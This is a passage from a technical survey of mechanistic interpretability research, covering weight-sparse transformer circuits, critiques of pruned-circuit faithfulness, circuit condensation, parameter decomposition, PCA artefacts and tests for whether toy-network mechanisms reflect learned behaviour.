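These networks are minimal in their number of non-zero weights, but not in their parameter count. When Gao and colleagues widened a network while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed, it predicted code better and its circuits became simpler. Widening also lengthens a full description of the network, which has to record the position of each non-zero weight. With 16 times as many possible positions, each weight takes about four more bits to locate. So the circuits became simpler while the networks grew in both parameter count and description length, two of the measures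 in the first section.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that require choosing between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then used a second training process to learn an on-off switch for each node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. A switched-off node stays at its average activation over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%.

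At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference comes from how connections are counted. Every non-zero weight between two remaining nodes counts as a connection, so if ten nodes feed ten others, a dense network has 100 connections and a sparse one might have ten.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on two-layer models trained on simple stories, but counted nodes instead. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. The main result therefore mostly holds, though the reduction is probably not 16-fold for every measure of size.

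Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build leading models this way, so the method's value depends largely on what it reveals about dense models.

### Two circuits a person can read

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

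Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second detects whether the average exceeds a threshold. If a flat list has one open bracket in ten tokens and a nested list has two, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens with no more open brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the network can be expected to close it wrongly with a single bracket.

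Gao and colleagues found this failure in the full sparse model, before any pruning, and also in dense models of similar ability. This is their most interesting evidence that the two kinds of model share a mechanism, because a circuit from one network led them to a mistake in another. But it doesn't show that the dense models use this particular circuit, because attention always takes a weighted average, so other ways of counting brackets with attention could also fail on long lists.

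### Readable but unfaithful circuits

Drawing a conclusion about dense models from one of these circuits requires two inferences, first from the pruned circuit to the full sparse network and then from that network to a dense one. Drori tested the first inference and found several cases where it fails.

| What Drori compared | Full sparse network | Pruned circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention when choosing "he" or "she" | Mostly on the person's name | Equal on every word |
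| One node's response to names | Positive for male names | Negative for female names |
| Probability of the correct pronoun when both people have the same gender | 81% | Often close to zero |

The last row comes from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can then succeed by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's gender. The same problem arose with the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the first section, where two mechanisms gave the same outputs on all the training data. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those produced circuits that used only the second rule, although the full network's answers on same-gender sentences show that it must have used the first.

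Drori also pruned a network for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the ordinary pronoun task at a similar loss. The nonsense rule would not have helped the network predict its training text, so pruning must have put the rule together from parts that did other things.

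Pruning can do this partly because transformers rescale their activations. Suppose the final activations have a length of 100, with a component of 10 towards the correct answer. Pruning might reduce the length to 2 and that component to 1. After rescaling, the share that favours the correct answer has risen from 10% to 50%, even though pruning removed most of the original component. When Drori kept the original scaling factors, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so rescaling isn't the whole explanation.

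It is unclear how far the criticism applies to OpenAI's own circuits, because Drori set removed activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits. Averages required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name, though Drori concedes that they may be more faithful. A commenter on the post said that averages had generally given smaller circuits than zeros in their own experiments.

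Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In that test, it must be possible to replace an activation that supposedly doesn't matter with its value on any other input, and to swap activations that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues argued that replacing activations with their averages is an acceptable substitute for this test, because unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That argument is reasonable for nodes removed at random, but less convincing when an optimiser searches for the combination of removals that helps most, as it did in the nonsense task.

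Some evidence does support the OpenAI circuits. Deleting a circuit's few nodes from the full network severely damaged the network's performance on the task, and Gao and colleagues checked three circuits by hand. Drori criticises only the pruning method and does not settle whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

### What lottery tickets do and don't show

A reader of Drori's post asked whether the nonsense result was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. According to the definition quoted in the discussion, a dense network with random weights contains small subnetworks that, "when trained in isolation", become about as accurate as the full network in a similar number of steps. Someone replied that those subnetworks are trained. In the earlier work that worried Drori, researchers instead got good results on vision tasks by choosing which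 parts of a random network to keep, without training its weights.

Both findings show that a large network can contain a subnetwork that is able to learn a task, or that performs it once the rest of the network is removed, but this subnetwork need not be how the trained network performs the task. The lottery ticket hypothesis might still help to explain why extra neurons make training easier, as they did in the XOR experiments described earlier.

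### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a set of "bridges" that connect it to a dense model. Before each attention layer and feed-forward layer, one function translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation and good results from hybrid runs, which begin in one model and finish in the other.

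Training with bridges is a demanding form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. Ordinary distillation compares only the final outputs, so the smaller network can compute them differently. Bridges also require the two models' activations to correspond at each sublayer. A four-layer model has eight sublayers, which allows 256 mixtures of sparse and dense sublayers, but the hybrid runs cover only those that switch once between sparse and dense.

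In one experiment, Gao and colleagues took text with a double quotation mark and changed one sparse activation that encoded the type of mark. They used a bridge to translate this change to a four-layer dense model, whose probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the other experiment, they changed an activation that encoded whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect on the dense model was weaker.

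These experiments suggest that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and uses it to determine its answer. They don't show that the dense model finds the opening mark the same way the sparse model does. A better test would disrupt the dense model's counterpart to the neuron that responds to any opening mark, and check whether the later attention layer fails to locate the start of the string.

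Gao and colleagues call it plausible that the same circuit patterns appear in sparse and dense transformers of all sizes, but describe their evidence as preliminary. They cite the fact that the same tokens tend to be hard for both kinds of model to predict, with a correlation about as strong as between dense models trained from different seeds. But a rare variable name would be hard for almost any model to predict, so this is weak evidence of shared mechanisms. They also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

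### Can anyone explain a single weight?

If sparse networks are simpler, we should be able to describe their individual weights, not just selected circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, using weights from feed-forward layers. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

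They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, that recovers 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 0.0009, that recovers only 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10%, so it is 80%, which passes the 75% threshold. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half the text, since such a rule would give little information about the weight.

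Because the language model generated about 100 rules for each weight, the best one could pass by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested that rule on new text, and then on ten more samples to see whether it passed reliably.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
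| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. They also depend on which language model writes the rules, and vary by up to about 30 percentage points on the less strict measure. However, the four models ranked in the same order with all four language models tried.

One neuron in the OpenAI model seemed to detect numbers and had nine non-zero input weights. Different weights responded to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so even a neuron with a simple label combined several more specific signals.

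The test shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. Rules based on nearby words also can't express conditions such as "inside an open string", so some weights without a reliable rule may still have a clear role. Still, about 85% of the non-zero weights in the more interpretable model had no reliable rule, so a sparse network is far from fully explained.

Single weights may be the wrong parts to examine, as the example with the matrix $M$ in the first section showed, so the low rates for dense models don't mean that their mechanisms are different. Neurons may be better units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computation can be described as sparsely with the neurons in language models' feed-forward layers as with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a small number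 of active features.

### Concentrating a behaviour by further training

Ordinary pruning searches for a circuit in a fixed network. In *Circuit Condensation* (August 2026), Senthil Kumar instead trains the network so that a smaller circuit is enough to produce a given behaviour. The paper covers eight language models with up to 4 billion parameters and four behaviours: completing sentences such as "John gave a drink to", matching verbs to subjects, continuing repeated sequences, and completing the documentation of Python functions.

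The nodes here are whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, so they are much coarser than in the OpenAI study. GPT-2 has 2,041 possible connections between them, and the largest model has 43,993. Each round of condensation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each remaining connection matters.
2. Cut the least important 30%. A cut connection carries the activation from a matched prompt with a different correct answer.
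3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the reduced model reproduces the original model's probabilities for the next token. The original weights stay fixed.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and general language ability stays within a similar limit. Otherwise undo the round and try a smaller cut.

In 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the final circuit was smaller than the one found by the best method for searching a fixed network, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without the training step, the same procedure gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32. Training without cuts didn't concentrate the behaviour, so the reduction depends on both training and cutting.

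Smaller circuits also allow checks that would otherwise take too long. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, which a computer can test in full. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits and found that 11 contained no smaller circuit that still worked. Most of the others had only one to three removable connections.

### Does the condensed circuit still describe the original?

Senthil Kumar found that the condensed circuit and the unmodified model chose the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples. The median Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities was 0.215, where 0 means identical probabilities. If the divergence has the same form as in training, the circuit typically gave tokens about 81% of the probability that the original model gave them.

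The condensed circuit also helped predict the original model's mistakes. Given one example that the original got wrong and one that it got right, the condensed circuit identified the original's mistake 89.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for an equally small circuit from the fixed network and 50% for guessing. It did better than the fixed network's circuit in 10 of the 11 settings where the comparison was possible.

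Step 3 trains the circuit to copy the original model's probabilities, including its mistakes, so both results are less impressive than they look. The circuit from the fixed network had no such training. The results show that the trained circuit also copies the model on new examples, but it could give the same answers by a different mechanism. Senthil Kumar similarly argues that matching outputs doesn't constrain what happens inside.

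Nearly all the condensed connections were also important in the original model. When the standard method was used to find a circuit in the original model, that circuit contained a median of 100% of the condensed connections, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size. Some of this overlap is inevitable, because condensation starts by ranking the original model's connections and cutting the ones that seem least important.

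The best evidence about the network's internal workings comes from GPT-2's completion of sentences with two names. Earlier researchers had assigned roles to 26 attention heads for this task. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of those 26, while a comparable circuit from the fixed network has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. Condensation kept all three heads that mainly copy the correct name but dropped three of the eight backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail.

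Senthil Kumar also changed the signal that, in the published account, marks the name to avoid. The answer flipped as predicted in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in unmodified GPT-2. The condensed circuit therefore matches the published account better than GPT-2 does. This is probably because condensation preserved much of the main mechanism but removed some of the alternative routes to the answer that ordinary training had produced.

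Condensation also changes the rest of the model a little. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by a median of 9% on articles that the procedure hadn't used.

None of the four behaviours is arithmetic. Condensing addition in GPT-J would be a useful next step because the smaller circuit might let researchers see how the feed-forward layers combine two helices. They could check the condensed model by patching in the nine-term helix for $a+b$. If this worked as well as it does in the original, the condensed calculation would probably be relevant to GPT-J.

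### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to write a network's weights as a sum of simpler parts, without changing the network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version with three aims: the parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A part is simple if it involves few layers and few directions within each layer.

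A small example shows how this differs from looking at single weights. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose that every input is a multiple of either (1, 1) or (1, −1). The input (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and all of this comes from the first part, because the second gives (0, 0). The input (1, −1) gives (2, −2), all from the second part. Each input needs only one part, even though both inputs use all four of the original weights. Setting any single weight to zero would damage the output for both kinds of input, so the method of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim would probably find no useful rule.

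In the first version, every part was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses parts that each belong to one matrix and have one input direction and one output direction, like both parts in the example. It also trains a function to predict how important each part is for a given input, instead of always selecting a fixed number of parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applies the approach to small transformers and describes an alternative, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which looks for parts that reconstruct the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

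The hardest problem is deciding which parts of the model are needed for a given input. Suppose two parts contribute +5 and −5 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, so a simple test would label both unnecessary, but removing just one changes the output by 5. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* therefore removes random combinations of the supposedly unnecessary parts, wholly or partly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversarial search to look for the most damaging combination. The important parts must produce the right output whichever of the others are present.

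The same cancellation could explain some of Drori's results, since pruning can remove nodes whose absence happens to push the output towards the desired answer. A commenter under Drori's post reported similar problems when pruning graphs built from parameter decompositions, and recommended adversarial removal to fix them. An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's solution is to limit it to one set of removals for a whole batch of inputs.

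Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model, decomposing 28 million of its 67 million parameters and leaving out the embeddings. They report finding parts with recognisable roles, including some that span several attention heads. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. A successful edit is better evidence than a good reconstruction because it tests a prediction about the effect of changing the mechanism. In a post about the paper, they say that adversarial removal seemed important for identifying which parts mattered, and that this casts some doubt on the circuits other methods find.

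### When a shorter description is wrong

A short description can reproduce a network's behaviour but be wrong about the steps that produce it. Suppose one feature activates a second, which determines the answer. A description that links the first feature directly to the answer is shorter and makes the same predictions until someone changes the second feature. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this failure in a toy network whose mechanism is known. Cross-layer transcoders, which replace a network's feed-forward layers with simpler functions that can skip layers, turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps.

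Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it reproduces a model's outputs, and explanatory faithfulness when its intermediate steps match too. They propose looking for the shortest explanation that keeps the error for each component within a set limit. The description-length score of Lan and colleagues instead lets a shorter network make up for a worse fit to the data.

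Parameter decomposition has an advantage here because its parts add up to the network's own weights. But many sets of parts have the same sum, and the method's training objective favours sets with few, simple parts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a decomposition may therefore reflect that objective instead of the model's own computation. Researchers have recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, but for a language model they have no known mechanisms to check the results against. Bushnaq and colleagues also note in passing that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

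## How to tell an artefact of compression from a learned mechanism

A small network, or a small description of a large one, can add correctly and still have features that ordinary training would never produce. These artefacts come mainly from the limit on the network's size, the formulas its designer built in, and the method a researcher used to analyse it. Each source needs its own tests. A researcher who retrains the network at a larger size can still analyse it wrongly, and even a correct analysis won't show what training would have done without the designer's formulas.

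### Three sources of artefact

A size limit can leave a network with strong connections that serve no purpose. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer where 4,096 tokens share a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The researchers multiplied the model's matrices to get the direct effect of each token on every next token. For the token "IN", the strongest of these connections favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. If the model could store every connection separately, nothing in training would make this one large.

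But neurons can respond to several features even when a network isn't short of room. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough room to give every feature its own dimension. Some neurons still responded to several features, because the random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for all of them and training didn't separate them. A neuron that responds to several features in a small network might therefore have done so in a large one too.

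The designer's contribution is easier to identify, at least when the code is public. In Zarechnev's adder, it includes the formula for the digits, the shared matrices and the frozen positions.

An analysis can also make a network look simpler than it is by discarding too much detail. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, distinguish between implicit and explicit cutoffs. An implicit cutoff is the level of detail below which a trained network stops representing its data. An explicit cutoff is set by the analysis, such as keeping only ten principal components. They argue that a good explicit cutoff should respect the implicit one. However, the paper is a research agenda, and they don't yet have a practical way to find a network's implicit cutoff.

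### Waves in data that don't oscillate

Many claims about curves in networks rely on principal component analysis (PCA). Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that PCA can return waves even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) explains that this happens when signals change smoothly or are shifted copies of one another.

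Suppose a researcher takes a measurement at each of five moments, and each measurement is the sum of two random numbers, scaled to have a variance of 1. Neighbouring measurements share one of their random numbers, and all other pairs are independent. If the researcher repeats this many times, the covariances between the five moments are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0&0&0\\0.5&1&0.5&0&0\\0&0.5&1&0.5&0\\0&0&0.5&1&0.5\\0&0&0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

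The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix. The table shows the first three, scaled for easy reading.

| Component | Values at the five moments | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.50 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87 | 30% |
| 3 | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 | 20% |

These are half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles of a sine wave, but the data are only slightly smoothed noise. The waves come from the shape of the matrix. Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, so multiplying by the matrix blends every value with its neighbours in the same way. A sine wave keeps its shape under such blending, because if $v_j=\sin(\theta j)$, then

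$$v_{j-1}+v_{j+1}=2\cos\theta\;v_j.$$

Slow waves shrink least, so they become the leading components. hardmath123 notes in *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* that people have found such loops in PCA plots of genetic data and of a neural network's parameters during training.

Shifted signals produce waves in a slightly different way. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all have the same bell-shaped response $z(t)$, each with a different strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. The response of neuron $i$ is then approximately

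$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

PCA therefore returns the bell, followed by its slope. The slope is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. In a more extreme demonstration, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 copies of one random sequence and shifted each by a random amount. PCA returned sine and cosine waves.

The same reasoning applies to number representations, with five digits in place of the five moments and neurons in place of the repeated measurements. If neurons respond similarly to neighbouring digits but otherwise at random, plotting component 1 against component 2 puts the digits on an open arc. PCA normally also subtracts each neuron's average, which changes the arc but leaves it open. An open arc is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond similar responses to neighbouring digits.

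Smoothness produces the slowest waves first and doesn't favour a period of 10 over one of 9 or 11. It could therefore produce a phantom oscillation that completes only one cycle over the numbers 0 to 99, but it can't explain the fast waves in language models, which appear as spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

PCA can also miss circles that are there. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* describes a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The transformer used four circles of similar strength, which together need eight dimensions, so the top two components contained only 30% of the variance. A plot of those two components showed a blob after training, much as it had before.

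The circles became visible when 575-lab looked at the plane for one frequency at a time. Between 97.6% and 99.6% of the variation in each plane was at the chosen frequency. Those figures are convincing, but 60% wouldn't be, because the method picks the plane that contains as much of the chosen frequency as possible, which puts the baseline at about 50%.

### Does the network use the pattern?

Causal intervention, such as activation patching, is the natural test after finding a good fit, because the strongest patterns aren't always the ones that matter. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two properties of a list of 32 bits: the value of one bit, and whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but in the network the researchers plotted,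 the top two principal components showed only the single bit. An analyst who kept just those components would have missed the second property.

The weights of the one-layer transformer with the "utions" connection were similarly misleading, because a large connection could be useful, harmful or irrelevant. The researchers therefore estimated how much each connection affected the predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, equivalent to giving the correct token about 1% less probability. The helpful connections that remained still outnumbered the original model's parameters, so removing the artefacts didn't make the network simple.

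An intervention can show that a pattern can affect the output, but the network may not normally use that pattern. Drori's nonsense task showed that pruning can assemble a working circuit from parts that ordinarily do other things. Researchers have intervened on a few very small networks, as Keane did with deletions in ARC's 432-parameter network, but nobody seems to have published interventions on the AdderBoard's trained entries.

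Shuffled and untrained controls test whether a good result would have appeared anyway. Fitting a formula to shuffled numbers shows how much of the fit is due to the formula's flexibility. An untrained network shows what comes from the architecture and the inputs. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a linear readout could recover the single bit from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so finding that bit in a trained network is almost no evidence of what training did. A pattern that passes both controls would not have appeared anyway, but the network might still not use it. These controls take little compute, but they too seem to have been only proposed for the trained adders, not run.

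A formula should also fit better than rivals with the same number of adjustable terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by comparing their nine-term helix with a nine-term polynomial. The comparison may still favour the helix, because they chose its periods partly by looking at the model's activations, and the count of nine terms doesn't include that choice. Their test on numbers left out of the fit helps with this problem, because a formula that suited only the fitted numbers would do badly on new ones.

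With Zarechnev's published radius and step, a parabola can pass close to all ten digits on his circular arc, missing each by at most half a percent of the arc's radius. A fit to those ten points can hardly distinguish a circular encoding from the parabolic encodings in the hand-coded adders, so "circular" describes the designer's formula better than the network's behaviour.

### Does the pattern survive a change of seed or size?

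Recurrence is informative only if researchers decide in advance what should recur. An earlier run by 575-lab used the same settings, data and seed as the modulo-113 network but ended with five frequencies instead of four. 575-lab attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the graphics processor, which grew over 40,000 training steps. The exact frequencies can therefore vary by chance even with a fixed seed, but both runs produced several circles of similar strength.

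Agreement between different architectures is more convincing than agreement between seeds alone. For the smallest trained adders, there is little evidence even from seeds, since Zarechnev lists only one successful seed for his 57-parameter network.

Gradually relaxing the size limit would distinguish its effects from those of the designer's choices. For the 57-parameter adder, a researcher could first replace the three-parameter digit formula with ten freely movable points, which takes 20 parameters. They could then separate the shared matrices and later add hidden units, training several seeds at each stage.

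If the arc disappeared once the points could move freely, it would be the designer's work. If it survived that change but disappeared when the network got more hidden units, the size limit would be the likely cause. Nobody has published this experiment. Zarechnev's record of failed constraints comes closest, but he changed more than the network's size between attempts.

In a related test, the researcher would copy the minimal network's weights into a larger network and continue with ordinary training. The new neurons need small random weights, because if all their incoming and outgoing weights were zero, they would receive no gradient and never change. The researcher would then check whether the original mechanism stays in place, spreads over the new neurons or is replaced by another.

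A mechanism that survives continued training is stable, but ordinary training might still not find it from random weights. The result could also depend on how long training continues, because a network that already adds perfectly has almost no error left to change its weights, and weight decay changes them slowly. This test, too, has only been proposed for the adders, but researchers have used it on another small network, where it helped overturn a widely discussed result.

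### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the compressed-computation toy model in their paper on parameter decomposition. A network with 50 ReLU neurons has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any given time. The obvious solution computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. When an ignored input is active, the average squared error is

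$$\tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx=\tfrac16,$$

so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and handled all the inputs about equally well. It therefore seemed to compute more non-linear functions than it had neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the training labels. The original network stored its 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions were nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, so reading an input back out also picked up a little of the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training a simpler network on the labels

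$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs. They call these labels noisy, but $M$ stays the same throughout training, so the network can learn it. This probably makes the task easier because neurons that serve several inputs leak some of each input into the wrong outputs. If the label for output 12 already contains a little of input 7, then a leak from input 7 to output 12 is partly correct.

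Several experiments support this explanation:

- With $M$ set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs.
- With a random $M$, the error fell as the entries of $M$ grew, up to a typical size of about 0.03.
- When a network trained with $M$ continued training on clean labels, its error immediately returned to that of the obvious solution.
- A network built from $M$ by a matrix factorisation, without any training, also beat the obvious solution for some sizes of $M$.

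The third experiment rules out the idea that mixing only helps training find a good solution, which then works without mixing. But the network built from $M$ didn't perform as well as the trained one, and its weights looked different, so Bhagat and colleagues haven't fully explained the trained network.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed how training measures error. With squared error, they also got the obvious solution. With the fourth power of the error, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Two outputs are enough to see why:

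| Errors on the two outputs | Average squared error | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Squared error favours getting one output right and ignoring the other, while a fourth-power loss favours moderate errors on both. The result was similar for every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, and differed little between seeds.

They found that each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and that each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. To test this, they moved the activations produced by one input onto another input's neurons, and the other input's output was then the largest in every case. They also compared versions of the design with only three adjustable numbers each. Sets designed by hand gave 1.12 times the trained network's loss and the network's own sets gave 1.13 times, so it hardly matters which neurons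 belong to which input.

This analysis is one of the most thorough of a network with too few neurons for its task. It shows that the size limit alone didn't determine the mechanism, because a network with the same number of neurons, 50, learned a different solution when the error measure changed. Language models are usually trained on neither measure, so the toy model doesn't settle whether they compute in superposition.

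### Noise, rounding and mistakes

How coarsely a network's activations can be rounded depends on how many values they have to keep apart. Suppose a network has $m$ activations between $-R$ and $R$, and can't distinguish values closer together than $\delta$. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, those activations can carry at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2R}{\delta}\right)^m$$

different messages. Litzenberger's running total needs about 20 billion distinguishable levels in a single activation. Zarechnev's trained adder has two activations for digits and needs to separate only the 19 possible sums of two digits. Five levels per activation would be enough in principle, although the sums lie along an arc and so need finer steps in practice.

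If a network fails when its weights are rounded to the precision that ordinary training uses, ordinary training probably wouldn't produce it. But surviving rounding doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a network, since ARC's hand-built network with weights of +1 and −1 would survive it too. Adding noise to the weights is a similar test with the same limitation. No one has published results from either test for the smallest adders.

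Predicting a network's mistakes on new inputs is a test that is harder to pass by accident, provided the researcher writes down the prediction first. ARC came close to doing this when it explained the errors of its ten-parameter network, and so did Gao and colleagues when they used their bracket circuit to find mistakes that dense models make.

An adder that makes no mistakes needs added noise for this test to work. In the simplified calculation for Zarechnev's arc, 1 + 9 is closer to the line between carries and non-carries than 5 + 5 is. Noise in the digit vectors should therefore spoil the carry more often for 1 + 9 than for 5 + 5, whereas a look-up table would give no reason to expect this difference. A successful prediction wouldn't rule out every rival explanation, because different mechanisms can make the same mistakes.

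### Nearly a million explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. They trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers to compute logic gates such as XOR. The networks were small enough for a computer to search their circuits extensively.

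Méloux and colleagues first looked for every circuit that computes the gate on its own. They then listed every way to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fits their activations. One XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer had 85 working circuits, averaging about 536 labellings each. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. These counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

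Many of these explanations come from the analyst's choice of threshold. For example, if a neuron's activation is $2a+b$, where the inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, the activation can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. To label the neuron as a logic gate, the analyst has to choose a threshold above which it counts as "on".

| Threshold | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $a$ OR $b$ |
| 1.5 | $a$ |
| 2.5 | $a$ AND $b$ |

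All three labels fit perfectly. Four such neurons could have up to 81 combinations of labels if the rest of the circuit is consistent with all of them. So the large counts partly reflect the analyst's freedom to choose a threshold, and that freedom grows with every neuron.

Causal tests didn't remove the problem of multiple explanations. Méloux and colleagues also started with candidate algorithms and searched for places where a network might carry them out, accepting only matches that passed every intervention. The median number of matches still rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. In the XOR example, two different algorithms both passed. Preferring simple or sparse explanations didn't single one out either. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that richer tasks narrow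 the possibilities.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control a network. Uniqueness matters more when we compare a small network with a large one, because if each has thousands of valid explanations, the two are likely to share some even if they work differently.

One response is to look for invariants, such as Schiffman's cores, across networks or across valid explanations. The three labels for the neuron above disagree, but they all depend on its activation putting the inputs in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. A researcher can report that order without choosing a threshold.

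Invariants only partly solve the problem. The task makes some of them inevitable. For example, any network that predicts a Markov chain has to track the current symbol. Others don't identify the mechanism, because different mechanisms can share them, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms share a map from two circles to one. An invariant is most useful when a network could have solved the task without it and an intervention confirms that the network relies on it.

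### The digit arc and the number helix

The table applies the tests to Zarechnev's arc and to the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. "Not run" means no published result seems to exist as of October 2026.

| Test | Digit arc (57-parameter adder) | Number helix (GPT-J) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal intervention | Not run, but the network receives its digits in no other form | Passed for addition: the fitted helix has 86% of the effect of the real activations |
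| Shuffled and untrained controls | An untrained copy would also have its digits on a circle | Passed the shuffled control: a helix fitted to shuffled numbers has no effect |
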